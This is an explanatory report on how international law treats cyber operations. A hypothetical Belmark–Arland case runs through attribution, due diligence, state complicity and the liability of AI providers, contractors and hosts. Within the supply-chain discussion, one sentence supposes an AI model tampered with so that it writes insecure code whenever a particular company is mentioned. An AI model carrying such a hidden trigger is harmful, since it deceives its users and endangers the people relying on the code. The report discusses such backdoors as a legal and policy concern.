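| Prima facie | Support the claim unless somebody rebuts it | Preliminary questions | Yes |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Make the claim more likely than not | Mostly territorial disputes | Yes |
| Clear and convincing | Make the claim much more likely than not | Claims of self-defence | Probably not |
| Fully conclusive, or beyond reasonable doubt | Leave the judges fully convinced | Genocide and criminal trials | No |

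Chen and colleagues think a single standard of proof for cyber operations would be impractical. They report that the prevailing view favours a sliding scale, where a state needs better evidence to justify a more severe response. Expelling a diplomat would require less evidence than disabling a server, which would require less than firing a missile.

This scale depends on the planned response, so it differs slightly from the one Higgins described, which depends on how serious the accusation is. If Belmark suspects Arland of causing a deadly blackout but intends only to protest, her scale requires strong evidence and this one requires rather little. The response seems the better guide when a government is deciding what to do, because a mistaken protest does much less harm than a mistaken attack. A court that has to declare a state guilty has more reason to consider how serious the charge is.

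Eichensehr, like the Tallinn experts, points out that a state under severe attack may have the least time and ability to collect evidence, which is a problem for both scales. A strict standard could leave Belmark waiting for proof while its hospitals have no power.

Governments have mostly kept their own standards vague. Germany wants "a sufficient level of confidence", Estonia wants reasonable but not absolute certainty, and the United States says states must act reasonably in the circumstances. Under any of these standards, Belmark could act on the 60% figure if it could persuade others that doing so was reasonable.

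Fan Yang, a law scholar at Xiamen University, argues in a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) that a public accusation meant to hold a state responsible should meet a stricter standard, close to clear and convincing evidence. The cases that used the lower standard were mostly about territory and rarely about wrongdoing.

### Who has to produce the evidence

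In court, the accuser has the burden of proof. An accused state can stay silent and still win if the accuser's evidence is poor, as Just Security explains in an article on the Myanmar case. Some writers would reverse this for cyber operations and make the state whose territory or equipment an attack came from prove its innocence. They argue that this state has better access to the facts.

Chen and colleagues agree that this reversal is not the law. It would also make Arland easier to frame, since anyone could force its government to defend itself by renting a server there.

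The group's Chinese and European teams disagree about what happens outside court, where nearly all of these disputes take place:

| Question | Chinese team | European team |
|---|---|---|
| Does the accuser have a burden of proof? | Yes, the principle also applies between the two governments | Others may expect it to support its claim, but a burden in the technical sense exists only before a court or similar body |
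| Must its evidence reach a certain standard before it responds? | Yes, though the threshold is hard to define | No fixed standard, but the accuser may be acting unlawfully if it is wrong |
| May it use evidence that it obtained illegally? | In principle no, and a response based on it should not count as lawful | Yes, if the accusation is correct, but it must answer for how it got the evidence |

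The last disagreement could decide the Belmark case. Belmark's best evidence is an intercepted message in which an Arland intelligence officer orders the theft. If Belmark broke into Arland's network to get the message, and argues that Arland's break-in violated Belmark's sovereignty, Arland can make the same complaint against Belmark.

The Corfu Channel case supports the European team's position, at least in court. British minesweepers violated Albania's sovereignty to collect mines as evidence, and the Court condemned the operation but still relied on what it found. Chen and colleagues say that no general rule excluding illegally obtained evidence has emerged since. The Chinese team relies on broader principles, such as good faith.

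### Whether Belmark has to show its evidence

Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser in 2016, said international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before taking appropriate action. He called disclosure a "policy choice" in a speech quoted in Just Security's *Cyberattack Attribution and International Law*. The UK government likewise says states have no general legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution.

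China and Russia have insisted since 2015 that states must substantiate their accusations. The UN's experts agreed that states should, but did not say the evidence had to be public. Chen and colleagues found no government whose official position treats publication as a legal duty, although Russia's comes close in tone.

The UN norm on attribution covers how a state reaches its conclusion. Under the norm, a state that suffers an incident should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. The experts' 2021 guidance adds the results of consultations between the states concerned. Belmark could therefore follow the norm fully without publishing anything.

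Yang would make consultation compulsory. An accuser would first have to raise the matter with the accused state in private, within a time limit, as World Trade Organization members do before a trade dispute. This might prevent some mistakes, but it would also warn Arland that somebody had noticed its contractor, which could give the contractor time to delete files.

Eichensehr accepts that current law does not require an accusing state to disclose its evidence but thinks it should. A state that publicly accuses another would have to provide enough evidence for other governments, security firms and academics to cross-check or corroborate the claim, by repeating the analysis or comparing it with their own information. The requirement would apply even if the accuser planned no further action.

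One of her reasons is that false accusations can distort customary law, which depends partly on what states do. If Belmark falsely accused Arland of attacking a power grid, and nobody could test the claim, Belmark might later cite the supposed attack as evidence that states regard power grids as legitimate targets.

Accusations made without evidence also tend to persuade only friendly governments. In 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia that its allies had blamed on Russia. It admitted it did not have the primary forensic evidence but said it had no reason to doubt its allies. A government friendlier to Russia would hardly have trusted them without that evidence.

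The main objection to disclosing evidence is that it can expose a source. When the FBI blamed North Korea in 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures, it published little evidence, citing the need to protect its methods. Many security experts were sceptical. The FBI later revealed that the hackers had carelessly used internet addresses that only North Korea used. Eichensehr argues that detailed American indictments and private-sector reports show how much governments can publish safely, and that fewer, better-supported accusations would be an improvement.

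Her standard works best for technical evidence. A security firm can check a list of addresses, but nobody outside Belmark can check an intercepted message without learning how Belmark got it. Whether the state ordered the operation is usually the most doubtful part of the case and the part that outsiders can cross-check least often.

### Why governments avoid legal accusations

Governments have named many culprits, but Chatham House found that they have not explicitly tied a public attribution to a breach of international law. Britain came close in October 2018, when it said that Russian military intelligence had carried out cyberattacks in flagrant violation of international law, but it did not say which rule Russia had broken.

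Some international lawyers think influential states, above all the United States and Britain, keep the law vague for strategic reasons. If the United States declared that a Chinese break-in was unlawful, China could quote the declaration the next time it caught American spies doing the same. Vague law leaves both countries free to continue. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* describes similar vagueness in states' recent positions, which reaffirm that international law applies but don't explain how.

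Governments may also avoid making legal claims against states because the evidence is too weak or too secret to use. *Speaking Without Escalating* (2026), by Klaudia Szabelka, a fellow at the London defence think tank RUSI, describes British officials who are confident about who is responsible but spend weeks discussing evidence, escalation and wording with allies. Szabelka's main example is the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which closed factories for five weeks and cost nearly £2 billion. The government did not publicly attribute the attack. But Szabelka writes that the suspects were criminals, so the case does little to explain why governments don't make legal claims against states.

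A better test is what governments do when their evidence is strong and public. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught Russian military intelligence officers near the headquarters of the world's chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, with hacking equipment in their car. The Netherlands published photographs and the officers' names that October. Few accusers will ever have better evidence, but the public accusations that followed still focused more on recklessness and norms than on particular legal rules. This supports the idea that this emphasis is a strategic choice, at least for countries with capable intelligence services of their own.

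It explains less about the others. Chatham House thinks legal claims would appeal more to weaker states, which have less to lose from a strict rule but may lack the evidence. Many accusations also concern spying, and the accuser may not mention the law because it doubts that the law supports its case.

Belmark would gain little from a legal claim in any case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some way, and Arland is unlikely to do so. According to Chatham House, no international court has yet heard a dispute about a cyber operation.

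### How far a provider's report would get Belmark

Suppose that Belmark's only evidence is a report by the AI provider, written much like Anthropic's. This is what it could do with it:

| Belmark's aim | Is the report enough? | What else it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise Arland in public | Yes, since no settled legal standard applies | Nothing, though others may not believe it |
| Meet Eichensehr's cross-checking standard | Only if the report contains indicators or similar detail | The electricity company's own logs |
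| Show that the contractor probably did it | Sometimes | Payment records, or an independent match |
| Show clearly and convincingly that Arland ordered it | Rarely | An intercepted order, a contract or a witness |
| Prove "fully conclusively" that Arland caused a deadly blackout | No | Several independent kinds of evidence, including some from inside Arland |

Anthropic's first report on GTG-1002 would have failed the cross-checking test because it included no indicators of compromise. Some cases in its September 2026 report would do better, although outsiders still can't check the prompts.

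A court would be wary of either report. In its 2005 judgment on a dispute between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice said that it treats with caution any material that comes from a single source or was prepared specially for the case. It prefers evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge. Belmark should therefore bring the provider's original logs and the engineer who can explain them, and use the published report mainly as a guide.

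Arland would probably argue that a company's report does not prove a fact by itself. That seems right, but a court can still use such a report to decide where to look for facts.

A provider's records occasionally contain traces of a state's order, but Belmark will usually need espionage or an insider to prove one. An intercepted message may be enough for Belmark's prime minister to decide on a response, and she can show it to a few allies in confidence. It is much less useful in court, where Arland's lawyers would see it too. A former employee of the contractor can testify openly, bring the contract and answer questions about it. But employees may know only what their manager told them, and Arland will say that Belmark paid them to lie.

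## Duties of states that host providers or shelter criminals

If Belmark can't prove that Arland ordered the theft, it can make the more limited accusation that Arland knew what the contractor was doing and did nothing to stop it. Belmark would not have to meet Article 8's requirement to show that Arland's government instructed or controlled the contractor. Arland's police and ministries are organs of the state, so their failure to act is Arland's own conduct.

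This accusation relies on the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop harm to other states when it knows the harm is coming from its territory. The duty could also apply to the country where the AI provider is based and to the one where the bulletproof host keeps its servers, even if neither government wanted Arland to have the plans.

### What the duty requires

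The usual authority is the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". It did not need to establish who had laid the mines.

An Albanian lookout reported the approaching warships at about one in the afternoon, nearly two hours before the first explosion. The judges found that Albania therefore had time to warn those ships, even if it had no time to alert shipping in general.

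Lawyers generally look for four things before they conclude that a state has breached the duty:

- It knew about the harmful activity, or perhaps should have known.
- It had the capacity to do something about it.
- It did not take reasonable steps.
- The harm to the other state was serious.

Chatham House describes the standard of knowledge as unsettled. Some lawyers require actual knowledge, while others accept constructive knowledge, meaning that the state should have known. The difference matters less once Belmark has sent Arland a detailed warning.

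States differ greatly in their capacity to meet these duties. In the Tehran embassy case, Iran had received calls for help and had police who could have answered them. Kiribati, a Pacific state of about 120,000 people, has far less capacity. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of a debate in July, its delegate said that the three people in the delegation were also responsible for the country's cybersecurity, incident response and related legal work. Nobody could reasonably expect Kiribati to trace a relay network overnight.

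The duty requires effort rather than results, so a government that investigates promptly complies even if it fails to catch the hackers. The Tallinn Manual limits the duty to harm with "serious adverse consequences", so a government would not breach it by ignoring a single scam email.

The activity must also be contrary to the other state's rights. This requirement is hard to apply to private criminals, because most rules of international law do not bind them. The Tallinn experts therefore ask whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out itself. Shutting down Belmark's hospitals clearly would be. Copying the network plans might not be, because governments disagree about whether spying violates sovereignty. A state that relies on due diligence therefore need not prove that the host state controlled the criminals, but it must still identify a rule that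 the operation would have broken.

A state that breaches the duty is also responsible only for its own failure, not for the attack. The Court awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre by trying. Belmark might likewise win a judgment against Arland and still receive nothing for its losses.

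### Whether it is binding in cyberspace

According to Chatham House, most states that have published a position on the question say that due diligence is a binding obligation in cyberspace. The European Union and African Union agree. France and Switzerland have said that a breach can justify countermeasures. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept that the duty is part of customary law.

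Supporters argue that the Corfu Channel rule concerns a state's territory, so it applies to servers there just as it applies to mines in the state's waters, and governments do not need to agree on a new rule for each technology. Sceptics reply that customary law needs evidence that states feel bound, and that governments have rarely acted as though they owed one another this duty online. They can also point out that states used the word "should" when they wrote the idea into the UN norms.

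The sceptics' position may partly reflect their interests, since a binding duty would fall heavily on the United States, whose companies run much of the world's cloud and AI infrastructure. Yet American governments expect other states to act. After the pipeline shutdown of 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the matter. He was applying the idea of due diligence without claiming that the law requires it.

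The dispute has lasted through several rounds of UN talks. Digital Watch, a digital policy news service, reported that when the previous UN working group finished in July 2025, some delegations complained that its final text did not adequately reflect due diligence. In July 2026 Switzerland asked for further work on the subject on behalf of 33 states, including Canada, which doubts that the duty is binding.

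### The norms on territory, help and supply chains

Three of the eleven UN norms apply whether or not due diligence is binding:

| Subject | What a state should do | Example from the Belmark case |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts | The country with the criminal server investigates when Belmark reports it |
| Requests for help | Respond to appropriate requests when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, including requests to curb attacks from its own territory | The provider's home country helps Belmark to stop an attack on its power grid |
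| Supply chains | Take reasonable steps to keep technology products trustworthy, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and harmful hidden functions | Arland does not have a software company hide spying code in an update that the electricity company will install |

The UN experts' 2021 guidance makes the norm on territory more practical. A state that learns of a wrongful act coming from or passing through its territory should take the steps reasonably available to it. If it can't handle the problem alone, it may ask other governments or private companies for help. The guidance adds that notifying a state that its territory is being used does not amount to accusing it of the attack, which should make it easier for Belmark to write to a friendly government.

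Tonga's experience shows why the norm on requests for help matters. In June 2025 ransomware encrypted its national health information system, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Tonga's delegate told the United Nations that foreign partners had helped restore the system. Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly blaming an affiliate of a known ransomware group. States have also set up a directory of contacts so that officials know whom to call in another country.

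An AI model can be part of a supply chain too. Someone could tamper with a model so that it writes insecure code whenever a user mentions a particular company. Under the supply-chain norm, governments should guard against hidden functions of this kind. The norm much less clearly covers an ordinary model that hackers find useful, since such a model is not a malicious tool.

Under the UN's 2015 report, states "must not" use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts, whereas they "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not commit such acts from their territory. The stronger wording on proxies makes sense because a state that uses a proxy unlawfully is already responsible under the ordinary rules. But it does little to help an accuser, who still has to prove that the hackers were working for the state.

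### What the UN's new forum did in 2026

The Global Mechanism, which replaced the working group, first met in March 2026 to organise its work. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, noted that this meeting produced no substantive outcomes and was not intended to. The Mechanism held its first real debates from 20 to 24 July.

UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists proxies among the delegations' main concerns, along with AI, ransomware and commercial hacking tools. The Netherlands called the blurred line between states and groups such as hacktivists one of the most problematic trends it saw. Pakistan complained in the United Nations debate about governments using criminal syndicates and private groups, and about the repurposing of commercial cloud infrastructure for intelligence work. Costa Rica wanted the forum to discuss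 how the law applies to specific operations involving proxies.

The working group's final report in 2025 had called for protecting AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a policy institute. By July 2026 many governments were also discussing AI as a means of attack. Australia said AI lowered the cost and skill needed to cause harm, and Greece expected the capabilities of the most advanced models to become widely available soon. New Zealand asked the forum to concentrate on what AI means for cybersecurity and leave general AI governance to other UN bodies.

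The session planned further meetings but produced no new rules on either subject. Two smaller groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. One will discuss new threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure, and the other will discuss the skills and institutions that countries need to protect it. AI fits within the first group's subject, but proxies may receive less attention unless someone raises them.

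Any results will go to the full session in 2027, where states decide by consensus, which will be difficult to reach. At the United Nations meeting, Russia again called for binding norms, while the United States said that the forum must not be used to create new binding agreements. But a binding version of the norm on territory would oblige Russia itself to act against ransomware gangs on its territory.

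### A state that tolerates ransomware gangs

The case for applying the duty is strongest when a state knows about a criminal group on its territory and can act against it. Suppose a gang in Arland locks the computers of Belmark's hospitals, and Belmark sends Arland the suspects' names, their server addresses and the payment records. Arland now knows about the gang and could act against it through ordinary police work. If it doesn't reply and the gang attacks another hospital a month later, Arland will find it hard to argue that it made a reasonable effort.

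Chatham House slightly overstates the case when it writes that Russia has shown no sign of investigating the large amount of cybercrime that comes from its territory. In January 2022 the FSB security service detained 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil and said it had acted on information from the United States. But the arrests make Russia's wider inaction harder to excuse, because they show that its authorities can find such people when they want to. British investigators also say that Evil Corp enjoyed protection, which suggests that ignorance does not fully explain the inaction.

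Arland would not have to send the suspects abroad. A state whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, as Russia's does, can prosecute them at home, seize their servers or freeze their money. If it did all this and the gang returned under a new name, the state would not be in breach.

The same reasoning applies to the country where the bulletproof host rents out servers. Its government may know nothing about Arland's contractor, but if foreign police have complained about the host for years, it knows what sort of business the host runs. Interpol told the United Nations meeting that an operation by more than 70 countries earlier in 2026 had led to nearly 100 arrests and taken down about 45,000 pieces of malicious infrastructure. With so many countries taking part, it is difficult for a government to say that nothing can be done about such hosts.

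### A state whose companies don't know whom they are serving

The provider's home country is in a much better position. While the contractor is using the model through a reseller, neither the provider nor its government knows about the theft. The widely known fact that hackers misuse AI models does not give them knowledge of a particular operation.

If the provider discovers the contractor, the government is not automatically treated as knowing too, because a private company is not an organ of the state. The government's duty would normally begin when the provider or Belmark tells it, and by then there may be little left to do. Anthropic, for example, was already banning GTG-1002's accounts while it informed the authorities and the affected organisations. The government could still make sure that the company has cut off access and is keeping its records, and that the victims know.

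Warning the victims is the step closest to what was at issue in the Corfu Channel case. If an official learns that Arland's contractor is inside Belmark's power grid and tells nobody, that silence is uncomfortably close to Albania's silence about the mines. An intelligence agency might want to stay silent so that it can watch the intruders for longer, but it would have to defend that choice if the power went out.

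Giving the warning would be less clearly a legal duty if the contractor were only copying plans. On the view that spying breaks no legal rule, the provider's government would have no binding duty to prevent it, although it might still want to help.

Relay networks such as QTFY's create the same situation in many countries at once. Their governments could hardly have known which home routers the hackers were using. But once the FBI supplied a list, a government could ask its internet companies to notify the owners, which would take fairly little effort.

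### A state whose developers release open-weight models

The duty applies least well to open-weight models. If Arland's contractor downloads a model and runs it in Arland, the operation does not use the territory of the developer's country. That country's government can't switch off the copy or see what the contractor asks it to do.

LAMEHUG, a malicious program that Ukraine found, used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba but sent its requests to Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. After Ukraine published its findings, Hugging Face could look for the accounts involved and disable their keys, while China could do almost nothing about existing copies of the model. A notice to Washington would therefore have been much more useful than one to Beijing.

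China might have been able to act before the release, for example by requiring the developer to test how much the model would help hackers. Whether the law demands this depends on whether due diligence requires a state to prevent harm or only to help end harmful activity that has begun, which Chatham House identifies as another open question. On the narrower view, a government has no duty when a model comes out, because nobody is yet using it to attack anyone.

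The broader view borrows from environmental law, under which a state should assess the risk before it allows a dangerous activity near a border. The analogy is reasonable for a model with unusual hacking abilities that testers have documented. It is weaker for a general programming model, which far more people use to write ordinary software than to attack a ministry. Even under this view, the developer's country would have to take reasonable precautions, not guarantee that nobody misuses the model.

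### When a state helps another state

Due diligence concerns what a state fails to stop. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility concerns what it does to help. A state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's internationally wrongful act if

- it knows the circumstances of that act, and
- the act would also be unlawful if the helper committed it.

Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act but need not be essential to it. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that the article reflects customary law.

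In 1986 American aircraft took off from British bases to bomb Libya, which accused Britain of direct involvement. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence and that it had therefore not assisted a wrongful act. A cyber equivalent might be a government that lets Arland's intelligence service use a state data centre, knowing that the service plans to black out Belmark.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but its commentary says that the helper must intend to facilitate the act. Supporters of this requirement argue that states could not cooperate with imperfect allies if they risked responsibility for everything an ally did. Critics say the requirement lets a government supply the means for an attack and then claim it did not intend one. James Crawford,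 who oversaw the completion of the Articles, suggested as a compromise that one can infer intent if a state is almost certain what its help will lead to.

Permitting a company to sell a general-purpose AI model will rarely qualify under either approach:

- The company is selling the model, not the state. In the 2007 genocide case, the Court said that complicity requires some positive action, whereas a state can breach a duty to prevent simply by doing nothing.
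- The government seldom knows that a particular customer works for a foreign intelligence service, let alone what that service is planning. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it.
- The accuser must first show that the operation was another state's wrongful act. Article 16 therefore brings back the question of control that due diligence avoids, and it does not cover help given to an independent criminal gang.

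An export licence comes closer, because a government that approves a sale has taken positive action. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips will produce more decisions of this kind. If officials approved a licence after their own intelligence agency warned them that the customer was preparing to attack Belmark's grid, Belmark could argue that the officials knew the circumstances, and perhaps that they intended the consequences. The argument would fail if the officials knew only that the customer's country has an active intelligence service.

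### Whether the duty would require mass surveillance

The most serious objection to a strong duty is that governments could meet it only by watching everyone. A state required to prevent every foreign operation on its territory would have a reason to make providers read all their customers' prompts, keep them for years and report anything suspicious. Customers such as hospitals, journalists and lawyers would lose their privacy, even though only a few customers were spies.

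Civil society groups raised related concerns in July. The Kenya ICT Action Network told the United Nations meeting that states must never use cybersecurity to justify censorship, internet shutdowns or the criminalisation of encryption. CADE's *APC urges UN Global Mechanism to prioritise human rights and inclusive cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Association for Progressive Communications, another digital rights group, called for more emphasis on human rights.

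The duty is usually understood as one of reasonable effort after notice. The UN experts' guidance of 2021 says that states are not expected to monitor all activity on their territory. South Africa described the duty similarly in July 2026, telling the United Nations that a state must take reasonable steps if it is notified of harmful activity. Under this reading, a government needs officials who can receive a complaint, courts that can order a company to keep records, and police who can follow up.

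This answers most of the objection, but it has drawbacks. AI agents can finish an intrusion in a few days, as they did in Taiwan in July 2026, so a notice will often arrive too late to help the first victim, though it may still protect the next one. A duty that depends on knowledge also gives governments a reason to avoid learning anything. A constructive knowledge standard, which covers what a state should have known, would discourage this, but courts would have to apply it carefully. If meeting the standard required reading every prompt, the surveillance problem would return.

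States can also abuse notices. Arland could report an exiled journalist's account as a hacking operation and ask the provider's government to close it or reveal who uses it. The UN guidance refers to notices given in good faith, and a reasonable response to Arland's notice would include checking the evidence before taking any action against the journalist.

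## When the company itself is answerable

Belmark can act against the companies involved in the theft without proving that Arland ordered it. Its authorities could prosecute or sanction the contractor, the AI provider or the bulletproof host, and the electricity company could sue. The outcome would depend largely on what each company knew, when it knew it, and what it did next:

| Company | What it knew before the theft | What it might do after a warning |
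|---|---|---|
| Provider | That hackers misuse AI models, but not that this customer was a hacker | Close the account, or keep taking the money |
| Contractor | The client, the target and the purpose | Finish the job, since the warning tells it nothing new |
| Bulletproof host | That many of its customers were criminals, but perhaps nothing about this job | Ignore the complaint, or move the customer to a new address |

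The provider is the least blameworthy company at first, but its response to misuse can change that. Anthropic reports that it disrupted every operation in its September 2026 report and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. A provider that responded this way in the Belmark case would be hard to blame. If it recognised the break-in but kept serving the reseller because the account was profitable, its responsibility would start to resemble the host's.

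### The contractor that knows its client

The contractor is the easiest company to hold responsible because it committed the break-in itself. Prosecutors can use ordinary hacking laws, as they did against i-Soon's staff.

Working for a government gives a company little protection in another country's courts. The Israeli company NSO Group sells spyware to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp sued it in California for using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it served, but an American appeals court rejected this in 2021. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025. The judge later cut this to roughly $4 million but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, which could hurt NSO's business more than the damages.

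A contractor that sells a tool and leaves the government to use it is harder to pursue, because prosecutors have to connect the sale to what the government did with it. In 2021 French judges placed executives of two surveillance firms, Amesys and Nexa, under formal investigation for complicity in torture over systems the firms had sold to Libya and Egypt.

### Helping to commit an international crime

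International criminal law covers genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Stealing network plans in peacetime is none of these. But suppose Arland and Belmark are at war, and Arland's army deliberately shuts down Belmark's hospitals using an AI system that a private company maintains. To convict the company's chief executive of assisting a war crime, prosecutors must show that

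- somebody committed or attempted the crime
- her help had an effect on it
- she had the required state of mind.

Courts disagree about how much effect the help must have on the crime. According to *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, Chatham House, 2026), some courts have required a substantial contribution, while other formulations include help that made the crime more likely. The helper does not need to know every detail of the crime.

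The larger dispute is about her state of mind. Under a knowledge standard, she is guilty if she knew that her help would contribute to the crime. In 1946 a British military court applied this standard to Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to the SS. Prosecutors had to prove that the SS used the gas to kill people in concentration camps, that the firm supplied it, and that the defendants knew how it was being used. They did not have to prove that Tesch wanted anyone to die. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy to death, but acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales.

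The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter standard by requiring an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An executive who knows about the hospitals but cares only about her fee would probably be guilty under the knowledge standard but might not be under this one. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem explain that British law is less demanding than the Rome Statute because she need only have intended to assist, even if she was indifferent to whether the crime happened.

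The purpose standard protects people who sell ordinary goods to unpleasant customers. The objection is that suppliers usually want to be paid and rarely want the crime itself, so a strict purpose standard excuses the most common motive for helping.

Another rule in the Rome Statute partly answers this objection. It covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose, knowing what the group intends. The contribution must be significant, but the helper need not belong to the group. If Arland's commanders had agreed to attack hospitals, and the executive knew this and kept the system running, prosecutors would probably rely on this rule.

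Wilmshurst and colleagues think the heads of digital service providers will often lack the necessary intent. They see a stronger case where an authoritarian leader develops domestic providers to carry out criminal policies. Chatham House likewise says that the chief executives of Russian hosting companies could be liable if they provide essential services for military attacks on Ukraine and the other elements of a crime are present.

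When an AI system causes harm by mistake, there may be no crime for its supplier to have assisted. If an army aimed at a military network and the system unexpectedly hit a hospital, the operator probably did not intend to attack civilians, so neither the operator nor the supplier would be guilty of the war crime of doing so.

An executive can also be liable for her staff's crimes if she knew of them, or consciously disregarded information about them, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule applies only to people under her effective control, so it does not cover ordinary customers.

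### The prosecutor's policy of December 2025

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies. On 3 December 2025 its prosecutor's office issued a policy on crimes that people commit or facilitate through computers. The American Society of International Law calls it the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to how new technologies affect its work. The Philippine broadcaster GMA Network quotes the office as saying it is prepared to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators".

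The policy has a passage on business, which appears in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025). The office will investigate crimes in the same way whether or not they take place in the course of commercial activity. If it has reason to believe that a company or its staff are involved, it may contact the company to

- put it on notice of its alleged involvement
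- encourage it to investigate internally or stop working with a customer
- prevent it from later claiming to be an innocent holder of criminal property.

A letter like this could change an executive's position even if prosecutors never charged anyone. She could no longer claim she hadn't heard about the customer's crimes, and if she continued the service, the letter would be evidence against her.

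The letter would also affect what the company could safely delete. CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse*, an article for people who run internet infrastructure, says routine deletion remains legitimate but the policy treats intentionally destroying evidence as an offence regardless of motive. A provider that always deletes prompts after 30 days would probably be safe if it had received no request to keep them, but not if it switched to deleting them daily after hearing from the prosecutor.

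The policy does not bind the judges, and it leaves ordinary hacking to national courts. Russia, China and the United States are not members of the Court, so an executive who stays in one of those countries is unlikely to face arrest. National courts may be a greater threat to the executive and, in countries such as France, to the company itself.

### American lawsuits over helping

A victim who wants compensation might sue an American provider in the United States. The Supreme Court has made this difficult by narrowing what counts as helping and by restricting who can sue over abuses by foreign governments.

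**Twitter v. Taamneh.** In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. One victim's American relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an attack. The relatives argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State was using their services, had removed too little of its material, and had recommended that material to users.

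The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. It held that the companies would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably participated in the shooting. They had offered the same services to everyone, their algorithms treated Islamic State's posts like anyone else's, and nothing connected them closely to the shooting. The justices worried that a broader rule would make a phone company liable whenever criminals made a call.

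The Court did not give general services complete immunity. It weighed the amount of help and the helper's state of mind together, so a weaker connection to the attack requires stronger evidence of intent to help. It also said a company might be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that selling it to terrorists amounted to assistance.

The Court applied similar reasoning in 2025, when it dismissed Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers. Mexico had alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and did not cut those dealers off. The Court thought this amounted at most to indifference. Belmark would face the same difficulty if it alleged only that an AI provider knew some resellers were careless.

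**Cisco Systems v. Doe.** Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, accused the American networking company Cisco of helping China persecute them. They alleged that Cisco designed a surveillance system that the authorities used to identify believers, whom they arrested and tortured. According to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, they also alleged that Cisco advertised its technology as useful for the crackdown and called believers "viruses" in internal documents.

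This was a much stronger allegation of knowledge than the one in Taamneh. It made no difference, because the Supreme Court ruled on 23 June 2026 that the plaintiffs could not use the laws on which they had relied. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* reports two votes:

- By 6 to 3, the Court held that judges may not create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, a law of 1789 that foreigners had used to sue over human rights abuses.
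- By 8 to 1, it held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not allow claims for aiding and abetting.

The Court did not decide whether Cisco had helped torture anyone. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts". Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling closes the courts to "virtually every future litigant" who wants to sue under the 1789 law for a breach of international law.

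Business lawyers welcomed the result because such cases were expensive to defend and could last for years regardless of their merits, as Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues point out in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*. But the ruling also protects a company whose own documents show that it knew what its customer was doing.

### What the rulings leave open for AI providers

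After Taamneh, an AI provider should be fairly safe from liability if its only connection to a terrorist attack is that the attackers had an ordinary account. A plaintiff could still argue that a model does more than a social network. Twitter carried messages that Islamic State had written, whereas an AI model may write the attacker's code and test it against a particular victim. The provider would reply that its model serves every customer in the same way. That would be less convincing if the company had built a special version for the attacker, or had kept the account open after its investigators recognised the attack.

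Cisco removes one route for foreign victims of a government's abuses, even if the provider knew about them. But some other routes remain:

- American victims can still use the terrorism law from Taamneh. It requires an attack by a group on the US list of terrorist organisations, which includes Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the country's armed forces. The attack must also be violent or dangerous to human life, so spying does not qualify.
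- The electricity company could sue for negligence under ordinary state law. It would have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty to someone who was not its customer, and that better precautions would have prevented the loss.
- Victims can try another country. In 2020 Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers to pursue a Canadian mining company over alleged forced labour, partly on the basis of customary international law. The company settled before trial.

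### When the customer is an army

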